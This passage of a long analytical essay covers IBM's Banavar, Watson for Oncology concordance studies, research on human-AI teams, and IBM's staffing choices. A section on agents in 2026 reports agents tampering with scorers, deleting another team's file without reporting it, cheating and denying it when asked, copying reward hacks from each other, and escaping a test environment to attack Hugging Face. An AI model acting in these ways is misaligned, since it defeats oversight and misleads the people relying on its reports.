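The third "myth" in the trust paper is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Banavar defined as "an autonomous, self-aware AI system with all human abilities including consciousness". He expected specialised AI, which supports tasks in well-defined domains, to bring much benefit "before AGI can even be contemplated". Although the paper lists AGI as a myth, he did not write that it was impossible. His definition makes AGI more remote than the usual one does, because it requires consciousness. Most researchers today would count a program that could do every office job but had no inner experience as AGI, but it would not meet Banavar's definition.

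He made the same argument in the Turing Lecture. According to BCS's account, a general machine would have to learn to write essays, negotiate and handle abstract ideas, in effect going through the entire education system. Banavar preferred to pick the tasks that matter for a given problem and use "narrow AI" on them, without waiting years for machines to catch up with people. In Dublin, Silicon Republic reported, he proposed that AI should "work with humans, rather than as humans". He opened with the trailer for *Morgan*, a 2016 horror film about a humanoid. Watson had helped to choose the trailer's scenes, but people had to finish it. He thought the humanoid, which he called the "Turing Android", was further away than most people realise, but that an assistant for radiologists was "near".

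Banavar does not appear to have commented publicly on superintelligence by name. When Selyukh asked him about HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he said only that it "kind of predates me". It was Campbell who called fears about AI "overblown", in an interview in May 2016. Campbell told Eadicicco that research on AI ethics and safety was worthwhile, but that these questions would not really matter for decades.

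Banavar came closest to discussing human-level machines in the Asilomar interview, published on January 19, 2017. One principle is that, because experts disagree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". He told Conn that this made sense. He defined intelligence as the ability to process information from all possible sources, predict the future and adapt to it, and thought it "entirely in the realm of possibility that machines can do that". He also strongly endorsed a principle that advanced AI could mean a profound change in the history of life on Earth, but immediately gave IBM's interpretation, that the change would come from people and AI working together. He considered this more realistic than "autonomous AI, which is too far out".

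Two days earlier, in its principles, IBM had ruled out consciousness and independent agency for cognitive systems. The two views are logically compatible, because Banavar's definition of intelligence covers prediction and adaptation but not awareness or goals. A machine could in principle become far more intelligent than any person without acquiring either. But under the Asilomar principle, people should avoid confident assumptions where experts disagree, and IBM made one about agency. Banavar's phrase "too far out" is a judgement about timing, which allows for autonomous AI later. If independent agency means the same thing as autonomy, IBM ruled out a possibility that its own chief scientist for cognitive computing had left open.

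### The dispute over Kenny's letter

In June 2017, after Banavar had left IBM, David Kenny, the senior vice president in charge of Watson, wrote to Congress about AI. *IBM Watson SVP to Congress*, in Becker's Hospital Review, dates the letter to June 27. Kenny was due to brief a new group of members interested in AI the next day. He rejected the "dystopian views" of "fearful prophets" who expected massive job losses or an AI "overlord", and wrote that people who worked on the technology could see that it did not support such fears. He said AI "will not replace humans in the workforce" and urged Congress to drop any idea of taxing automation. He also dismissed a universal basic income as a solution.

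In his letter, Kenny illustrated the daily consequences of not knowing with the same three examples, in the same order, that Banavar had used in his *Harvard Business Review* article. Kenny was more categorical about jobs than Banavar had been in the lecture four months earlier, since he did not mention menial work disappearing, at least in the passages that became public.

Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* called the remarks "as self-serving as they were reckless" and quoted two critics. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that the "fearful prophets" on jobs included the Nobel laureates Robert Shiller, Michael Spence and Paul Krugman, and that those on runaway machines included Alan Turing. Russell's list is a good answer to Kenny's appeal to IBM's practical experience, because many of the people on it had at least as much expertise. Russell was less fair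 when he said that IBM wanted to hide the risks rather than study them. Kenny had written that people have a right to ask how a system reached its suggestions and that companies have a duty to answer, and IBM had a research programme on AI ethics.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, made the more useful criticism. Kenny had written that critical decisions need human judgement and that AI does not change this. Tallinn replied that this would be true "if things go well", but that someone first has to solve the hard technical problem of making an increasingly autonomous system stop and hand control back when such a decision comes up. The same problem applies to the unsupervised work that Banavar described to Selyukh, because a person can make the critical decisions only if the system detects them or somebody is watching.

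Francesca Rossi defended the letter as an ethical and practical approach, and said that "uninformed parties" were raising unfounded fears. Gizmodo introduced her as a professor at the University of Padua, but she was also a researcher at IBM, so she was not commenting as an outsider.

### The ladder and AI in 2026

Banavar's slides include a chart called "Metrics of Progress", a ladder of what a machine would have to master to reach professional competence. It runs from primary school to the professions and includes examinations and much vaguer abilities, such as "manage contradictions" and "break rules". The chart is a useful checklist for AI in December 2026, though it can't be judged as a forecast because it has no dates. Five of its rungs are passing the bar exam, writing technical papers, conducting experiments, evaluating ideas and formulating goals.

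AI had reached the first by 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam. It has also reached the second, at least in mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

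The record on experiments is mixed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November figures are less encouraging. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Agents' abilities are uneven, so they can complete some tasks that take a person days but fail many that take a few hours.

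The speed of improvement matters as much as the current level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set. In March 2025 the figure had been about one hour. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

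Evaluating ideas is harder for AI models. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. It also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated the test designs of newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

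The gap probably comes from the way developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when software can check the answer, as with a proof or a piece of code, but badly when success is hard to define or takes years to show, as with the choice of a new line of research. The result looks rather like Banavar's division of labour between calculation and judgement. But he called judgement "uniquely human", and if the gap comes from the difficulty of checking answers, it may close as developers find better ways to check them.

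People at OpenAI still formulate the goals. They set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. That fits Banavar's belief that nobody would build cognitive systems to direct themselves. But it is weak evidence about what the systems could do, because OpenAI is describing who is responsible for these decisions, not reporting that the models failed a test of making them.

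Banavar was further off about how AI would progress. He expected advances to come from narrow systems built for particular domains, and he saw general systems as a distant prospect. The models that now write proofs and run experiments are general-purpose language models, which can also draft a contract or explain a scan. They were broad first, and that breadth made them useful to specialists. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

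## Watson in hospitals, people working with AI, and IBM's conduct after 2017

In the 2015 post under Hamm's byline, Banavar reported that Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore was about to adopt Watson for Oncology, his main example of augmented intelligence. Hospitals in Thailand, South Korea and China also tried it, and over the next few years doctors published studies on how often it agreed with them.

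### Agreement with doctors

Watson for Oncology sorted a patient's possible treatments into three groups, labelled "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Researchers compared these groups with the choices of a hospital's multidisciplinary team, in which oncologists, surgeons, pathologists and radiologists decide on a treatment together. They usually counted a case as agreement if Watson had put the team's choice under "recommended" or "for consideration".

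Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine non-randomised studies of 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. Their main figure is 81.5% agreement between Watson and the medical team, using a generous definition that includes treatments Watson listed only "for consideration". Seven of the studies, covering 1,738 patients, gave a full breakdown. Watson "recommended" the team's choice in 55% of these cases, listed it "for consideration" in 29%, advised against it in 10% and did not offer it in 6%.

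Agreement also varied by country and type of cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists 93% agreement for breast cancer at an Indian hospital but 76% in a Thai review. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement on 250 patients in Shanghai. But in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) found only 54.5% agreement on 235 stomach cancer patients in the Chinese city of Qingdao, even after excluding 63 patients whose cases Watson did not cover.

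About half the disagreements in Qingdao arose because Watson did not offer a drug combination that is common in China, which the hospital there had given to 55 patients. If Watson had offered it, agreement would have risen to 77.9%. Watson left it out because its advice came largely from American guidelines and from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York hospital whose expertise IBM had promised to spread, and so reflected that hospital's local habits as well as its expertise.

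IBM was also involved in some of this research. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study led from a Bangkok hospital, had co-authors from IBM's Watson Health business. The company had an interest in the results, though that doesn't make them wrong.

### Why agreement does not show that patients did better

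A second opinion can change a patient's treatment only when it differs from the first. Suppose that Watson and a team of doctors agree on 82 patients out of 100, and the doctors follow Watson's recommendation for the other 18. If Watson's recommendation is better for 12 of those 18, 12 patients gain and six lose. If it is better for only six, six gain and 12 lose. The agreement rate is 82% in both cases. It would also be 82% if the doctors always ignored Watson, although the system would then have no effect on patients.

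Tian and colleagues did look at survival. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for 30.0 months on average, and the others for 16.4. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the cancer. But the doctors entered the patients into Watson only after treatment, so its advice can't have helped them. The patients who received unusual treatments may well have been harder to treat. Six of them, for example, took a drug established as a third line of treatment, for use after others have failed.

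A proper test of Watson would randomly assign some doctors or patients to use it and then compare survival. It would also need to include the doctors who were supposed to benefit most, general physicians who rely on Watson because they have no team of specialists. The published studies mostly compared Watson with such teams, who could recognise a poor suggestion, so they provide little evidence about general physicians without one.

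Other evidence was worse for IBM. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project but never used the system routinely with patients. Auditors from the University of Texas System criticised the hospital's handling of contracts and payments in a report that became public in February 2017. They did not judge the science, and IBM maintained that the project had worked as research. In July 2018 the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents that recorded unsafe and incorrect advice from Watson for Oncology and attributed it partly to training on a small number of invented cases. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the most alarming example came from a test and did not involve a real patient. IBM said it had kept improving the system in response to feedback.

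Rometty defended Watson throughout, telling Bloomberg in September 2017 that it was "exactly where we thought it would be" and that by the end of the year IBM would have trained it on what causes 80 percent of the world's cancers. In January 2022, under her successor, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, saying it wanted to concentrate on cloud computing and AI for businesses. The sale is evidence of a commercial failure, but neither it nor the studies of agreement can establish whether Watson's advice was good.

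### Do people and machines do better together?

In the same post, Banavar made the broader claim that people and machines would produce "better results than either one on their own". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this claim on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the experiments yielded 370 results in total.

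Vaccaro and colleagues distinguished "human augmentation", in which a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, from "synergy", in which they do better than either alone. They measured each with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Augmentation was substantial, at +0.64. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, at −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On average, then, AI did extend what people could do, as IBM's slogan has it, but Banavar's stronger claim did not hold.

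The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI produced synergy (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, as Banavar recommended. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence, as Watson did, or an explanation of its answer, as Banavar had asked.

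The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations performed worse (−0.27) when people had to choose among fixed options and better (+0.19) when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because there were only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

These experiments used older systems, and many used tasks that would never come up in a job. Later trials of doctors working with language models had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of the physicians with a language model and half without. Access to the model made no significant difference, although the model alone scored much higher than the physicians. In 2025, *From Tool to Teammate*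 reported a trial of a system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. This helped the 70 clinicians considerably, but they still did no better than the AI alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On questions where the AI had little confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers, much as Watson gave doctors its top few answers. The table compares these results with two examples from Vaccaro and colleagues.

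| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Diagnosis by 50 physicians | 74% | 16 points above people alone | 76% | *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* |
| Diagnosis by 70 clinicians | 75% | 90% | 82–85% | *From Tool to Teammate* |
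| Questions on which the AI had low confidence | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | Xu and colleagues |

In the last row, people with help slightly outperformed the AI. But Xu and colleagues found that people improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions, not by catching the AI's mistakes. Across all the questions, combining people and AI raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. It could have raised accuracy further, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was not a useful guide to when to ask a person.

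*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a follow-up on tasks related to AI safety, found a larger potential gain from combining people and AI. On 12.7% of 3,957 items, a group of people working without help was right and the AI was wrong. Always knowing which to believe would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. No method in the study came close to this consistently, and people who had the AI's help corrected fewer of its errors. Pairing a model with people offered more potential than pairing two models, which suggests that people and models make different mistakes. Banavar was right that the two have different strengths, but it is hard to know which to rely on in a particular case.

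Some combinations of people and AI do succeed. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), which covered more than 2,000 written medical cases, groups that mixed physicians with language models made better diagnoses than individual physicians, single models, or groups of only physicians or only models. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing a language model's recommendation, which had started from a standard planning algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the model with the algorithm or people with the algorithm.

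Other successes are harder to interpret. In the 2026 study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI assistant raised the share of consultations in which physicians named the right diagnosis among their top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. This is augmentation, and it matters to a patient who will see a physician in any case, but showing synergy would require a comparison with the AI alone.

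The invented doctor who knew about her patient's summer in tick country was useful because she had a fact that Watson lacked. In most of these trials, people and AI read the same written case, which removes that advantage, so the results are a little unfair to Banavar's argument about physicians, who meet their patients. But the advantage shrinks as the software gets access to more of a patient's history, and a doctor's right to overrule the AI is less useful if she can't tell when to use it. IBM acknowledged part of this problem in its 2023 paper on augmentation, where it described both "automation bias", the habit of always following an algorithm, and the opposite habit of refusing its advice.

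### Choosing the goal and choosing the method

When Banavar told Selyukh in 2015 that a system could pursue its goal without supervision, the risk was small because Watson mostly returned answers. AI agents in 2026 write and run code, delete files and send messages, and they choose most of the steps themselves.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating included tampering with the software that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8%, for Google's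 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent achieved the goal the person had chosen, but nobody who asks for more space lists every file that must be kept, because a human colleague would know which ones to keep without being told. Any goal short enough to write down leaves out most of what the person cares about. The agent's training determines how it handles what was left out, which is why models with the same 25 assignments could differ so widely.

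These figures need some caution. Faisal reports that the margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Rates in a test may not match those in ordinary work. Still, a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million runs, which somebody would have to find.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had already found the same behaviour. It counted a model as cheating when it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own account of its work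 could therefore miss the problem.

Checking the result at the end may not be enough when many agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A person who catches a cheat also has to keep the other agents from seeing it.

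In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents had not chosen their final goal, so Banavar could still say they were not self-directed in his sense, which leaves out the choices that caused the damage. The continuous human oversight he asked for in the 2016 trust paper holds up much better than his answer to Selyukh.

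### IBM's own jobs

Rometty was more careful about jobs in the September 2017 Bloomberg interview than IBM had been in its submission to the White House. She said AI would completely replace "a very small percentage" of jobs but would change all of them. She wanted schools and colleges to be "fundamentally revamped" in response.

In May 2023 Arvind Krishna, who had succeeded Ginni Rometty as chief executive in 2020, said that IBM would slow or pause hiring for back-office roles such as human resources. About 26,000 employees held such roles, which did not involve direct contact with customers. Krishna said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of them, or about 7,800 jobs, within five years. Critics took this as an admission that IBM meant to replace people after all.

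Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, replied that the remark had been taken "a little bit out of context". In an interview that Westfair Online summarised, she estimated that 2% of jobs at IBM would disappear, another 2% would be new, and the remaining 96% would change. She called AI "really a supplement". Her figures are closer to Krishna's than they seem. IBM had roughly 300,000 employees by her count, and 7,800 jobs would be 2.6% of them. But the risk was much higher in the back office, where it applied to almost one job in three.

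IBM's 2023 paper cites an older IBM study in which Dakuo Wang and colleagues asked the company's data science employees about automating their work. People in each role thought that their own work was too complex to automate, but that software could more easily take over their colleagues' work.

Krishna said in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human-resources employees, but that IBM's total employment had grown because the savings had paid for more programmers and salespeople. That November, IBM announced that it would cut a low single-digit percentage of its workforce, or at least a few thousand people. It described the cuts as part of a regular review of the skills it needed and did not attribute them to AI. Outsiders have no good way to check this explanation, because a company that moves money from administration to software can describe the same decision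 as automation or as a change of strategy.

In February 2026, however, LaMoreaux said IBM would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people expected AI to do. IBM had rewritten these jobs so that junior programmers would spend less time on routine code and more with customers. Her reason was that a company that stops hiring beginners will later run short of experienced managers. This is better evidence for IBM's view of augmentation than a slogan, because the company was spending its own money. But IBM did not publish the number it was tripling, so the promise could mean a few hundred jobs or many thousands.

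Meanwhile, IBM was selling AI partly as a way to need fewer people. Krishna told the trade magazine CRN that AI could raise productivity by 30 to 40 percent (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO Krishna*). He listed doing the same work or more with fewer people among the things customers needed help with. In September, *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* (Knight, 2026) described how IBM's finance and human-resources chiefs linked gains from AI to decisions about staff.

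### Training and the purpose principle

IBM has always responded to job losses by offering training. In 2021, before setting its target of two million learners in AI, it promised to provide 30 million people with new skills by 2030. Both targets are based on the number of learners, but someone can finish a course without finding a job.

IBM's own research also raises doubts about which skills people will keep. In a survey of human-resources chiefs and employees, IBM (2026) found that 71% of the chiefs considered the ability to supervise, check and override AI the most essential skill for their workforce. Only 29% of employees ranked judgement as important, and 60% worried that AI was eroding their skills, most often critical thinking. If those worried employees are right, using AI weakens the ability people need to oversee it. Banavar's team had raised a similar problem in 2017, and IBM evidently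 still had no general answer.

None of IBM's staffing decisions broke the purpose principle of January 2017, which commits IBM to designing technology that extends human capability and does not mention employment. Software that lets one human-resources officer do the work of five extends her capability, so it satisfies the principle even if the other four lose their jobs. The later wording, "not replace", is harder to reconcile with Krishna's account, because software that handles routine requests on its own does replace some human thinking. IBM could answer that the software frees people for better work, but that is true only of those who keep their jobs or find new ones. The staffing decisions do clearly conflict with IBM's assurances to the White House and Congress that AI would not replace workers. By 2025, IBM's chief executive was describing how AI had replaced workers at the company.
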